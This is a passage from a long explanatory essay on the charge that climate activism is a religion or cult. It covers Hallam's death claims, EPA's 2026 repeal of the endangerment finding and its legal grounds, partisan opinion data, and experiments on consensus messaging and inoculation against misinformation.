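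These critics mistook the deadline for ending fossil fuel use for the date of extinction. The sentence in the post meant that humanity would die out at some point if people were still burning fossil fuels after 2023, so human survival in 2023 could not refute it. The sentence was still wrong, because it misrepresented Anderson, who told the Associated Press in 2023 that it was a "complete fabrication" of what he had said and that he would never make such a statement.

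Anderson's remark about the ice was a fairer target for critics. In March 2023 the Australian commentator Rita Panahi quoted it as Forbes had printed it and added, "This aged well." Anderson replied that he had been talking only about floating ice, and had said that none would remain by 2022 at the rate of loss scientists were then observing. Forbes had quoted him making an unconditional forecast. No other outlet reported the lecture, so it is hard to tell which version is right, but the ice outlasted the date in both. Anderson says this is because Greenland's glaciers protect the last 15 to 20 percent of the floating ice. A reader could reasonably trust his next forecast a little less, but one chemist's remark in a lecture is weak evidence about the reliability of the IPCC's projections.

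### Claims of mass death

Extinction Rebellion's first demand was that governments "tell the truth" about the climate, but its founders made claims that had little support. In April 2019, co-founder Gail Bradbrook said on British television that her two sons would not have enough food "in a few years". Williams quoted this in his article and reasonably asked what her claim was based on. That August, Hallam told the BBC that climate change would bring the "slaughter, death, and starvation" of 6 billion people this century, and added, "that's what the science predicts".

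Climate scientists contradicted Hallam within days. Four researchers reviewed the claim for Science Feedback's *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam*. Amber Kerr, who studies agriculture, could not see how food shortages would kill more than tens of millions of people, or at most the low hundreds of millions, even in the worst case. Ken Caldeira knew of no good peer-reviewed study that gave Hallam's figure any substantial likelihood.

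Patrick Brown explained why crop forecasts can mislead. They usually compare future yields with what farmers would have grown without climate change, not with today's harvests. Technology had raised yields by 100 to 200 percent while the world warmed, and farmers can respond to lower yields by planting more land.

The fourth reviewer, Peter Kalmus, was more sympathetic. He agreed that science did not predict 6 billion deaths, but thought nobody could confidently rule them out, since climate change might contribute to a nuclear war. His argument is a reason to take extreme risks seriously, but it does not support Hallam's statement, which presented the deaths as a scientific prediction.

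In October the BBC interviewer Andrew Neil pressed Zion Lights, an Extinction Rebellion spokesperson, for the scientific basis of such claims. Lights conceded that scientists disagreed about them, according to Hot Air's *Former Extinction Rebellion spokesperson* (2023). The University of Bath blog post *Testing XR's claims* (2019) judged that Neil did better in the exchange. Lights later left the group and said climate activism had a cult problem.

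Extinction Rebellion UK's *Statement on Zion Lights, Michael Shellenberger and the Breakthrough Institute* (2020) conceded that people had "understandably" questioned the 6 billion figure, but accused Lights of using it to damage the group's credibility. The statement also listed climate contrarians with links to Shellenberger, an American critic of environmentalists, and to the Breakthrough Institute. Those links were irrelevant to whether Lights was right about the number. The statement is some evidence of hostility to a dissenter, although political parties treat defectors much the same.

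Hallam continued to make such claims. In a 2023 BBC interview he said that a billion deaths were "effectively locked in", which Lynas (2023) disputed. He has since helped to found a campaign called 4 Billion Dead, whose name refers to his claim that, according to British insurers, four billion people could die at 3°C of warming. In climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), the climate scientist David Armstrong McKay traced the number to a table in a report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter. The table showed how a display of climate risks might work, and was labelled illustrative and "not a prediction or central scenario". One of the report's authors confirmed to Armstrong McKay that the death figures were not based on scientific analysis.

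Others misread the table too. The Guardian had reported the number without explaining that it was hypothetical, and a few senior scientists had made similar guesses. Johan Rockström, for instance, had said it was difficult to see how a world 4°C warmer could support eight billion people "or maybe even half of that". Armstrong McKay warned that presenting such guesses as predictions could encourage skepticism and fatalism. He offered better-supported figures, including estimates that climate change will contribute to about 250,000 deaths a year in the coming decades.

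Hallam's record supports the religion charge better than potted plants or burning eyes do, because he kept predicting death on an enormous scale after scientists had publicly corrected him. But this is evidence about Hallam in particular. Climate scientists were among those who corrected him, though they could have welcomed a frightening number.

Thunberg's post and Hallam's interviews were especially useful to contrarians because both credited the claim to science. Goldman advised laypeople to look at experts' track records, and a false attribution adds someone else's failure to the scientists' record. Someone who saw only Trump Jr.'s image could not have known that a news site had invented the extinction warning, or that the scientist had disowned it three months earlier.

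## "Climate cult" and "climate change religion" as the language of government

Most of the people who called Thunberg's followers a cult were columnists with no power over emission rules. In March 2025 Lee Zeldin, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), spoke of a "climate change religion" while announcing that he would reconsider the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. Politicians had used similar language for more than twenty years, but mostly as legislators, candidates or former leaders.

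### From a Senate speech to a presidential primary

On July 28, 2003, Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, gave a long speech about climate science on the Senate floor. He asked whether man-made global warming could be "the greatest hoax ever perpetrated on the American people" and said it sounded like one. Much of the speech was about disputed research and the cost of the Kyoto Protocol. Calling global warming a hoax implied that scientists were lying, but evidence of that kind could show at most that they were wrong.

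The Senate was about to consider a bill by John McCain and Joseph Lieberman to cap American emissions. It rejected the bill that October, 55 to 43. Senators from coal and car-making states had other reasons to vote no, so the result doesn't show that Inhofe persuaded anyone. Inhofe was also making the religion charge by the time Crichton testified before his committee in 2005.

Václav Klaus, president of the Czech Republic from 2003 to 2013, had lived under communism. In *Blue Planet in Green Shackles* (2007), he argued that environmentalism now posed a similar threat to freedom, and he too likened it to a religion. Czech presidents have little control over energy policy, but Klaus gave the comparison to religion the backing of a European head of state.

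Tony Abbott won the fight over Australia's carbon tax by campaigning mainly on household bills, and his government repealed the tax in 2014. He made his best-known religious comparison three years later, when he was no longer prime minister. He told a London audience that primitive people had once killed goats to appease the volcano gods, and that modern countries were sacrificing their industries to the "climate gods".

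The businessman Vivek Ramaswamy urged Americans to abandon the "climate cult" throughout his campaign for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination. In a televised debate in August 2023, he also called the "climate change agenda" a hoax. His best argument was that many environmentalists oppose nuclear power, which produces almost no carbon dioxide. He concluded that they cared more about controlling people than about lowering emissions. Their opposition is a fair reason to doubt some activists' judgment, but people also oppose nuclear power because of its cost or waste, and some climate activists campaign for it. Ramaswamy withdrew in January 2024 after finishing fourth in Iowa. Donald Trump, who won there, had called global warming a hoax for years.

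### Zeldin's announcement

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered EPA to recommend within 30 days what to do about the endangerment finding, the agency's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Zeldin recommended on February 19 that the agency reconsider it, so the review was under way before he made his best-known remark about it.

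That remark came on March 12, when EPA (2025) announced 31 actions against existing rules and programs. In the press release, Zeldin said the agency was "driving a dagger straight into the heart of the climate change religion". He said this would lower the cost of living, increase American energy production and bring back car industry jobs. He offered no evidence that climate scientists or officials ignore contrary facts.

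Zeldin used the phrase to describe all of that day's actions, but several had little to do with climate, such as reconsidering limits on mercury from coal plants, fine particles in the air and wastewater from power stations. Someone could think that climate policy rests on faith and still want less mercury in the air. In a Wall Street Journal column that EPA reprinted, he applied the phrase more narrowly to the endangerment finding, the social cost of carbon (an estimate of the damage from each extra ton of carbon dioxide) and "similar issues". He called the finding "the Holy Grail of the climate change religion", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

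Inside Climate News' *Faith Leaders Push Back After EPA Head Disparages Climate Action as 'Religion'* reported that American faith leaders and scholars responded with confusion, sadness and anger. Baptist News Global connected Zeldin's language with an older campaign among conservative evangelicals. It quoted the historian Neall Pogue, who wrote that one of the campaign's most effective arguments was that environmentalists worshipped the earth and were plotting to impose New Age religion and a single world government. Zeldin's complaint was about cost, and he did not mention a rival god or a plot.

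*EPA Jumps the Shark* (2025), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, accused Zeldin of "drinking the Kool-Aid", an allusion to the poisoned drink at Jonestown. This turned the cult label on Zeldin with no more evidence than he had given. The post also made the more useful point that many skeptics had stopped denying that greenhouse gases are dangerous and now argued that cutting emissions was futile or harmful. Within a year, EPA itself relied on a futility argument.

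### The proposal and the scientists' reply

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit a pollutant from new vehicles if the administrator judges that it adds to air pollution that threatens people's health or welfare. The threat only has to be one that "may reasonably be anticipated", in the statutory wording quoted in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026). The endangerment finding set no limits itself, but EPA needed it before it could limit greenhouse gases. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012.

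Officials had also talked about the original finding in political terms. According to Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?*, Lisa Jackson, the administrator at the time, linked it to President Obama's call for a low-carbon economy and promised millions of green jobs. Understanding why an agency acted requires reading its legal reasoning as well as its publicity.

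Zeldin released the proposal to repeal the finding on July 29, 2025, at a car dealership in Indiana. EPA argued that the law did not let it regulate greenhouse gases, that vehicle rules were costly and futile, and that the science was too uncertain to support the finding. The press release from EPA (2025) did not mention religion. In it, Zeldin said that "many stakeholders" had told him earlier administrations had "warped science", which is closer to accusing them of deceit than of religious faith.

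He had also used the religion charge hours before the announcement, when he told a conservative podcast that the repeal would be "a dagger into the heart of the climate change religion" (Chemnick, 2025, *Zeldin previews his big climate move. Here's a fact check*). EPA then publicized the coverage, including a Breitbart headline with the words "Holy Grail of the Climate Change Religion".

For the scientific part of its case, EPA cited a report by the Climate Working Group. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen the group's five members, scientists skeptical of mainstream climate research. The report accepted that people were warming the planet but argued that others had overstated the danger. ENR's *Feds Announce Plan to Scuttle Climate Emissions Control Efforts* quotes a passage that calls climate change "real" but "not the greatest threat facing humanity". Scientists can examine a claim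 about the size of a danger, and they examined this one.

The climate scientist Andrew Dessler led 85 researchers who reviewed the report and called it "not scientifically credible", according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*. Another 114 public health researchers sent EPA a similar rebuttal. Dessler said the five authors had ignored research that contradicted them and not put their work through peer review.

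The epidemiologist Kristie Ebi said the report correctly cited her finding that some crops grow faster in air with more carbon dioxide, but left out the effect on their nutritional value. When researchers doubled the carbon dioxide, the protein in wheat and rice fell by about 10 percent and the B vitamins by about 30 percent. Ebi pointed out that the two grains together supply almost half the calories people eat.

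In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on science, concluded in their own assessment that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that even stronger evidence now supported it. They wrote that the evidence of present and future harm was "beyond scientific dispute". At EPA's public hearings in August, the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, testified that emissions were endangering Americans. Eos, the society's magazine, reported that the vast majority of speakers wanted to keep the finding. However, people who volunteer to testify are not a representative sample of the public, so the hearings are weak evidence of how popular the repeal was.

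Two environmental groups meanwhile sued over how the Energy Department had formed its panel. A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to hold open meetings, release their records and include a fair balance of views. The government argued that the law did not cover the panel. A federal judge rejected that argument in September 2025 and ruled on January 30, 2026 that the panel had broken all three requirements, according to the timeline kept by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The court found that the panel had done more than exchange facts and had given the department "substantive policy 'advice and recommendations'", in a passage quoted in *Why the US Endangerment Finding Matters*.

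The judge ruled on the panel's legality, not its science. Dismissing the report's claims about crops or temperatures only because officials had chosen the panel unlawfully would be a genetic fallacy. The reviews by Dessler's group and the National Academies matter more here because they addressed the evidence.

### The grounds of the final rule

EPA announced the repeal on February 12, 2026 and published it six days later. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives three grounds, none of which depends on whether environmentalists are religious.

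EPA's main argument was that "air pollution", in this part of the law, covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog does. Carbon dioxide from a car harms people indirectly, by adding to a global stock of gases that warms the planet. EPA also argued that it could not declare a danger in one document and set the standards in another, as it had done in 2009.

The obvious obstacle is *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 case in which the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants". EPA argued that the Court had interpreted the Clean Air Act's general definition of a pollutant and had not ordered the agency to find that these gases endanger the public. On this reading, a gas can be an air pollutant without contributing to "air pollution" in the sense that triggers vehicle standards.

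The second ground was the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides an issue of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to strike down the Clean Power Plan's approach to power stations. EPA argued that the country's response to climate change is such an issue, and that Congress had never clearly authorized the agency to decide it.

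The third was futility. EPA estimated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from every American vehicle, old and new, would lower the projected global temperature in 2100 by only 0.037°C and the projected sea level by 1.4 centimeters. Actual standards would achieve less because they apply only to new vehicles and do not eliminate their emissions. EPA halved the estimates to roughly match the strictest recent rules, which gave 0.019°C and 0.7 centimeters. It compared the 0.037°C with the 0.14°C variation in measured global temperature from 2016 to 2025, which was almost four times as large.

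The benefit would be hard to detect, but that comparison doesn't show it would be worthless. Temperatures vary from year to year, while the extra warming would remain. Judging each source separately also lets countries and industries excuse themselves as too small to matter. EPA made this argument in 2009, when it projected that American vehicles would produce about 4.3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and said that all countries and industries must "do their part". A supporter of the repeal can reply that Congress should decide whether to spend trillions of dollars on such a small share of the problem. People on either side of this disagreement about law and cost can accept the same climate science.

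EPA did not adopt its earlier argument that the science was too uncertain. The agency wrote that Zeldin still had "concerns" about the science behind the 2009 finding, but that under its reading of the law it could not settle them in this rule. In a footnote, it said it was not relying on the Energy Department report "for any aspect of this final action", partly because of commenters' concerns. EPA also set aside the National Academies' conclusions. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, the agency wrote that the repeal was "a matter of statutory interpretation" and outside the Academies' purview.

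Dessler thought EPA had dropped the report because it "couldn't defend it in court". *Why EPA might purge climate skepticism from its endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) had already reported in December that the report's legal troubles put the repeal at risk. But EPA had another reason to prefer a legal argument. A later administration could answer doubts about the science with a new finding. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program points out that if the courts agree that the Clean Air Act gives EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, no future administration could use it to regulate them. The scientists and the lawsuit may have helped change the official reasons for the repeal, but they did not prevent it.

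### The rhetoric around the rule

EPA's press release for the final rule, *President Trump and Administrator Zeldin Deliver Single Largest Deregulatory Action* (2026), repeated the religion charge. In it, Zeldin said that "some" referred to the finding as the "Holy Grail" of the "climate change religion", without mentioning that he had called it that himself. Trump used language closer to the hoax label, calling the finding "one of the greatest scams", according to The Journal's *Trump's EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change*.

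The release also explained that EPA had reached its futility estimate with the same types of models that "climate change zealots" used. In the rule, the agency said it assumed, only for the purposes of this decision, that the models were valid. EPA was not contradicting itself, since lawyers often accept an opponent's figures for the sake of argument. But an estimate that depends on climate models cannot also be evidence that people trust those models on faith.

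In April 2026 Zeldin spoke to the Heartland Institute, a think tank that rejects mainstream climate science, and told the audience to "celebrate vindication", according to CBS News' *EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin tells climate skeptics to "celebrate vindication"*. An EPA spokeswoman contrasted the agency's science with "doomsday models designed to scare the public into compliance". Heartland had campaigned against the finding in 2009 and could fairly celebrate its repeal, but the repeal did not vindicate its view of the climate, because EPA had expressly declined to rule on the scientific dispute.

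The Environmental Law Institute's *Defending the Indefensible* takes Zeldin's March 2025 announcement as evidence that he had already made up his mind. It argues that he avoided asking the National Academies for advice because an honest review might have contradicted Trump's claim that climate change was a hoax. The early statements do suggest that Zeldin had settled on the outcome, as does the executive order that preceded them, but the statements do not show that calling climate policy a religion led him to it.

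The repeal is therefore weak evidence that the religion charge changes policy. EPA could have written the same rule without the charge, and it had a popular argument in the $1.3 trillion it said the repeal would save. The charge may still have helped Zeldin politically. People who believe that climate scientists are preaching a faith will be less troubled when the government sets aside their findings, though nobody has measured how many listeners reacted that way.

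### The challenge in court

Health and environmental groups sued as soon as EPA published the rule, and Massachusetts and 24 other states and territories sued in March. In April, opponents also asked EPA to reconsider the rule because the agency had relied on modeling it did after the public comment period closed. On October 5, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the rule while the case continues, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. It also refused to pause the case while EPA considers the requests, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for written arguments. The court has not decided whether the repeal is lawful. Analysts said in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) that the dispute was almost certain to reach the Supreme Court.

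Eighteen young people also made a religious argument in the case. They argue that the repeal will increase pollution and so substantially burden their religious freedom, which the federal Religious Freedom Restoration Act protects. As in Tim Nicholson's case in Britain, a court could recognize their beliefs without deciding that climate science is a matter of faith. In its October ruling, the court held only that they had not met the "stringent" requirements for suspending the rule.

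### The partisan gap and its causes

American opinion on climate change split along party lines well before Zeldin took office. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, roughly half of both Democrats and Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

In Pew Research Center polls, the gap continued to widen, mainly because Democrats became more worried. In 2022, 78 percent of Democrats called climate change a major threat to the country, up from 58 percent about a decade earlier. The share of Republicans who agreed rose only from 22 to 23 percent. If politicians' use of "hoax", "religion" and "cult" had been steadily turning Republicans against the science in those years, Republican concern should have fallen. But the polls don't rule out an effect, because the words might have offset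 something that would otherwise have raised concern, such as stronger evidence or more damaging weather.

In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of overall concern from 2002 to 2010. They tested whether extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, the economy, advocacy and signals from politicians explained its changes. Signals from politicians and the state of the economy had the largest effects. News coverage mattered too, but it largely followed those two. Extreme weather had no effect, and publicizing the science had very little.

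Brulle and colleagues provide the best evidence that political leaders influence concern about the climate. But they measured leaders' signals mainly through congressional votes and statements, so their results cannot separate the effect of a senator calling warming a hoax from that of a senator quietly voting against a bill because of its cost.

Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal put more weight on the economy in *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change* (2012). They argued that the recession best explained the sudden drop in concern after 2008, and pointed to similar changes in Europe, where American party politics could hardly have been responsible. Their account explains the general drop better than why Democrats and Republicans kept moving apart afterward.

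In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that news reports on climate change carried more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican doubters, and that Republican voters became more skeptical after Democrats' messages. Some Republicans may have rejected climate warnings because Al Gore and Barack Obama endorsed them, and would have done so even if no Republican had called the subject a religion.

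None of these studies can show how much the religion charge, the cult label or the hoax label contributed. The politicians who used them also voted against climate bills, warned about energy prices and attacked Democrats, often in the same speech. Their supporters heard all of this together, from people they already trusted. Even polls taken just before and just after March 12, 2025 would not separate these effects, because Zeldin attacked the "climate change religion" and promised a lower cost of living in the same sentence.

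## What climate scientists and advocates tried in reply, and what tests found

Climate scientists and advocates have answered attacks on their credibility in several ways since Crichton's speech, and psychologists have tested some of these replies on thousands of people. Most of the tests concern misinformation in general, especially the false claim that climate scientists disagree about the cause of warming. Participants in the main experiments did not read articles that called environmentalism a religion or activists a cult, so the results are only indirect evidence about how to answer those accusations.

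### Stating the scientific consensus

Some advocates publicize the scientific consensus because they believe that most people rely on experts but wrongly think the experts are divided. In a 2013 survey cited in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, only 42 percent of American adults thought that most scientists believed global warming was happening, and 22 percent put the agreement among climate scientists above 80 percent.

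The 97 percent figure comes from a 2013 study by John Cook, who founded the website Skeptical Science to rebut contrarian claims, and his colleagues. They rated the abstracts of 11,944 papers published from 1991 to 2011. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming. Of the rest, 97.1 percent accepted a human cause. Contrarians object that the percentage leaves out most of the papers, but a scientist studying crop yields has little reason to restate what causes warming. The team also asked authors to rate their own papers and got almost the same percentage.

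Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* that people who learn how widely scientists agree become more likely to believe that warming is real, human-caused and worrying, and that these beliefs lead them to support action. In an experiment with 1,104 Americans, raising people's estimates of the agreement increased their belief in climate change.

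The largest international test supports the beginning of this chain better than the end. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, analyzed answers from 10,527 people. Participants first estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. On average they guessed about 12 points too low. The researchers then randomly gave each person one of three statements:

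- 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening.
- 97 percent agree on this, and 88 percent agree that climate change is a crisis.
- 97 percent of dentists recommend brushing twice a day (the control group).

Everyone then read about an upcoming film as a distraction, gave a new estimate, and answered questions about their own views. The researchers reported the differences between groups as Cohen's d:

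d = (average in the message group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The plain 97 percent message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations (d = 0.47). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read it gave a higher estimate than about 68 percent of the control group. The effects on people's own views were much smaller: 0.10 for believing that humans are the main cause, 0.06 for believing that climate change is happening, 0.05 for worry and 0.02 for wanting society to do more about it. For that last question, the data were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect as if it had a positive one. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis did not make the message more effective.

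Most participants came through social media and mailing lists, and 68 percent had a university degree, so the sample was not representative. The message did not backfire among people on the right or those who distrusted climate scientists. Both groups changed their estimates more than others did, mainly because they started further from 97 percent. The message may have less effect as more people hear it. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, published in 2025, participants' average estimate was already 84.9 percent.

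Critics object that the message is an appeal to authority. Crichton told his Caltech audience that consensus was the business of politics, not science. He was right that scientists do not establish the cause of warming by counting papers. The count is still useful to Goldman's novices, who cannot assess the research themselves. But the message gives no reason to think the experts judge independently, so someone who sees climate science as a church can accept the count and take it as proof of conformity.

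This may help explain why participants changed their estimates of scientists' opinions much more than they changed their own opinions. A simpler explanation is that they could answer the estimate question by repeating a number they had just read.

### Refusing the word "believe"

Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University and an evangelical Christian, tells audiences that she does not believe in climate change. In *I Don't Believe in Climate Change*, Hayhoe (2016) explains that many political and religious conservatives liken climate change to a new religion "that worships the creation rather than the Creator". People who accept the science unwittingly reinforce this comparison when they divide the public into those who "believe" in climate change and those who do not. Hayhoe thinks this wording makes climate science look like a competitor to the faiths that nearly 85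 percent of Americans already belong to.

Gina McCarthy, who ran the EPA under President Obama, told Republican senators that climate change was not a religion but "a science fact". According to The New Republic's *You Can't "Believe" in Climate Change*, she made little impression on them and should have spoken instead to advocates who talk about believing in climate change. Her answer also did not rebut the charge that environmentalism is a religion, since a person can accept a scientific fact on faith.

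In a 2015 interview with the Boisi Center at Boston College, Hayhoe said that carbon dioxide will have its effects whatever people believe, just as someone who does not believe in gravity will still fall after jumping off a cliff. This is true, but anyone can watch an object fall, while few people can check a climate projection. Hayhoe partly conceded this in the same interview when she said that nobody has time to study every subject, so people have to choose whom they are going to "believe".

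*To Believe is Not to Think* (2021) gives some support to Nerlich's warning to scientists about the word. Researchers asked people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete sentences, and in all five places they routinely used different verbs for religious beliefs and matter-of-fact ones. The study did not test whether a scientist who avoids the word persuades more people.

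Pollsters may have more to gain from careful wording. *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap*, a 2026 study of evolution, suggests that religious people may answer factual questions based on what they accept rather than what they know. Its survey at a religious university therefore began the questions with "According to science". A climate poll could do the same to distinguish people who do not know what scientists have found from those who know but reject it.

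Some Christians dislike the sharp line that Hayhoe draws between science and faith. The Stream's *A Challenge to Evangelical Climate Scientist Katharine Hayhoe* accuses her of unjustifiably privileging science over faith. Her reply leaves Crichton's view of religion largely unchallenged, because it contrasts evidence-based climate science with religion. But Hayhoe does not treat faith as a defect, and she also uses it as a reason to act.

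### Evangelical leaders, the pope and a lecture

Religious advocates can answer the fear that environmentalism is a rival faith in ways secular scientists cannot. In February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative with a statement that human-caused climate change was real, that it would hurt the poor most, and that Christians should respond. They asked the federal government to require emission cuts through market-based methods such as tradable permits.

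The effort did not unite evangelicals. According to New America's *Climate Care*, some ministers who had joined it later disowned the issue or quietly backed away, and climate skepticism became a stronger part of evangelical identity. New America also notes that Richard Cizik, a vice president of the National Association of Evangelicals who had recruited signers, had to resign. Conservative leaders had complained in 2007 about his climate work, but he left in December 2008 after supporting same-sex civil unions in a radio interview, so his departure is weak evidence that evangelicals punished him for his climate views.

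Pope Francis reached a larger audience in 2015 with *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) about care for the earth. In it he called for "a new dialogue about how we are shaping the future of our planet" (quoted in USIP's *On Climate*). In a 2016 paper, Nan Li and colleagues compared American surveys from just before and just after its release. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics tended to find the pope less credible on the subject. People who follow the news already differ from those who don't, so the comparison does not show that the encyclical caused the split. It does suggest that many Catholics did not simply adopt the pope's view.

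Shortly before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, Pope Francis, the Orthodox patriarch Bartholomew and the archbishop of Canterbury issued a joint appeal. Clingerman and Veldman (2022) judged in *Where Conversations Happen and Values Emerge* that decades of such statements have had little concrete effect on policy. Noll (2024) still argues in *Separating religion from climate communication leads to failure* that communicators cannot simply ignore religious understandings of climate change. Benadi (2025) describes an irritated scientist at a workshop on climate and religion who said there was "no time for imagination, religious or otherwise".

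After Hayhoe moved to Texas, churches and women's groups invited her to speak. She told the Boisi Center that many listeners asked how the climate could be changing if God was in control. She began to talk about her own faith so that they would not take her for a "stereotypical atheist tree-hugging scientist". Hayhoe (2019) wrote that she had chosen her field because of her faith, since climate change harms the poor most.

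Two studies measured the effect of her lectures. Brian Webb and Doug Hayhoe (2017), in *Assessing the influence of an educational presentation on climate change beliefs*, surveyed 88 students before and after a lecture at Houghton College, a Christian college in New York. dana1981 (2017), in *Study*, a post on Skeptical Science, reported that 48 percent became more accepting that warming was happening and 39 percent became more accepting that humans were causing it. Dealing with it became a higher priority for 55 percent. The lecture worked about equally well live or recorded, and with or without a part correcting common misconceptions.

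In 2019 Doug Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb repeated the exercise with a recorded lecture at Houghton and evangelical colleges in Texas and Canada. At Dallas Baptist University, which had the most conservative students, the share who thought warming was happening rose from 51 to 87 percent, according to Physics World's *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate* (2019). The Dallas students took another survey a month later, and most of the gains were still significant.

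Students who watched a version without the Christian material changed their minds just as much, except on a question about Christian responsibility. The researchers suggest that the setting mattered more than the religious content, because an evangelical college had in effect endorsed the speaker. But all the students saw the same speaker in a similar setting, so the researchers couldn't tell whether her faith or the college's endorsement mattered.

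Calvin Beisner, founder of the Cornwall Alliance, objected in The Christian Post's *What if evangelical students heard more than one side* that the journal article did not disclose that Doug Hayhoe was the lecturer's father. The family tie is a good reason for independent researchers to repeat the study, but it does not account for the students' answers. Beisner also complained that the students had naturally moved toward the only side they heard. This is a more serious problem for judging how long the change would last outside the lecture room, where the Cornwall Alliance and others argue the opposite.

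### Exposing organized doubt

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, follows a small group of prominent American physicists, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, through disputes over smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Members of the group questioned the evidence, often with support from industry or conservative think tanks. Seitz had helped run a research program for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. The book quotes a 1969 tobacco industry memo that summed up the tactic as "Doubt is our product."

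Like the religion charge, this reply is partly an argument about motives, and a physicist who takes tobacco money may still be right about the sun. Oreskes and Conway portray the physicists less as hired liars than as committed Cold Warriors who saw environmental regulation as a step toward socialism. The book's strongest evidence is that the physicists had cast doubt on several dangers that later research confirmed.

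*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested part of this strategy in an experiment with 714 Americans. One group read a mock news article that gave contrarian scientists as much space as mainstream ones. Another group read the same article after reading how the tobacco industry had staged a false debate to confuse the public. The article alone lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement to 63.5 percent, compared with 68.9 percent in a control group. The average was 70.0 percent among people who read about the tobacco industry first.

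The tobacco story also reduced participants' trust in contrarian scientists by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it did not increase their trust in climate scientists. Their support for climate policy hardly changed. The text described a tactic and did not reveal who had paid any particular contrarian, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of exposing funding.

### Inoculation

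The warning about the tobacco industry is an example of inoculation, or telling people about a misleading technique before they meet it, so that it persuades them less. The name comes from an analogy with vaccines. A communicator warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weakened form of the argument and refutes it.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, first asked 1,000 Americans about six common contrarian claims. The most familiar and convincing was that scientists do not agree. The researchers then chose a real example, a petition that claimed more than 31,000 American scientists had signed a statement denying evidence of catastrophic warming. In an online experiment, 2,167 people estimated the agreement among climate scientists before and after reading different combinations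 of texts:

| What participants read | Average change in estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A neutral word puzzle | +0.4 |
| The 97 percent message | +19.7 |
| The petition | −9.0 |
| The 97 percent message, then the petition | −0.5 |
| The 97 percent message and a general warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The 97 percent message, a general and a detailed warning, then the petition | +12.7 |

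The petition eliminated the effect of the 97 percent message. The general warning, that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest disagreement, preserved about a third of the effect. The detailed warning, that fewer than 1 percent of the signers had a background in climate science and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, preserved about two-thirds.

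Republicans who read the 97 percent message and then the petition, with no warning, ended about 8 points lower than they started, while Democrats and independents hardly changed. Only 390 Republicans took part across all six groups, so this comparison rests on few people. But it suggests that a slogan about consensus may be a poor defense on its own among the people most likely to hear it attacked.

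Cook and colleagues used the same petition in a second experiment, with 392 Americans. Their warning described an old advertisement in which 20,679 physicians supposedly endorsed Lucky Strike cigarettes, and explained the trick of presenting people without relevant expertise as experts. It did not mention the petition. The average estimate of scientific agreement was 54.5 percent in the control group, 44.5 percent among people who read only the petition, and 51.6 percent among those who read the warning before the petition.

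These average differences were not statistically significant. The results were clearer among strong supporters of free markets, who became less accepting of climate science after reading the petition unless they had read the warning. Average support for climate policy did not change significantly, but the warning narrowed the gap in support between people who did and did not favor free markets.

A larger study was much less encouraging. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023) tested six short inoculations against twenty real contrarian messages from Twitter, with 6,816 participants. The messages made people feel less positive about climate action (a standardized effect of −0.33) and weakened their belief in climate change (−0.16) and their environmental behavior (−0.24). Some participants read one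 of the inoculations before seeing the messages. One stated the scientific consensus, another stressed that climate scientists were trustworthy, and others weighed the pros and cons of climate action or asked people to think about accuracy. The study found almost no evidence that any of the six protected people.

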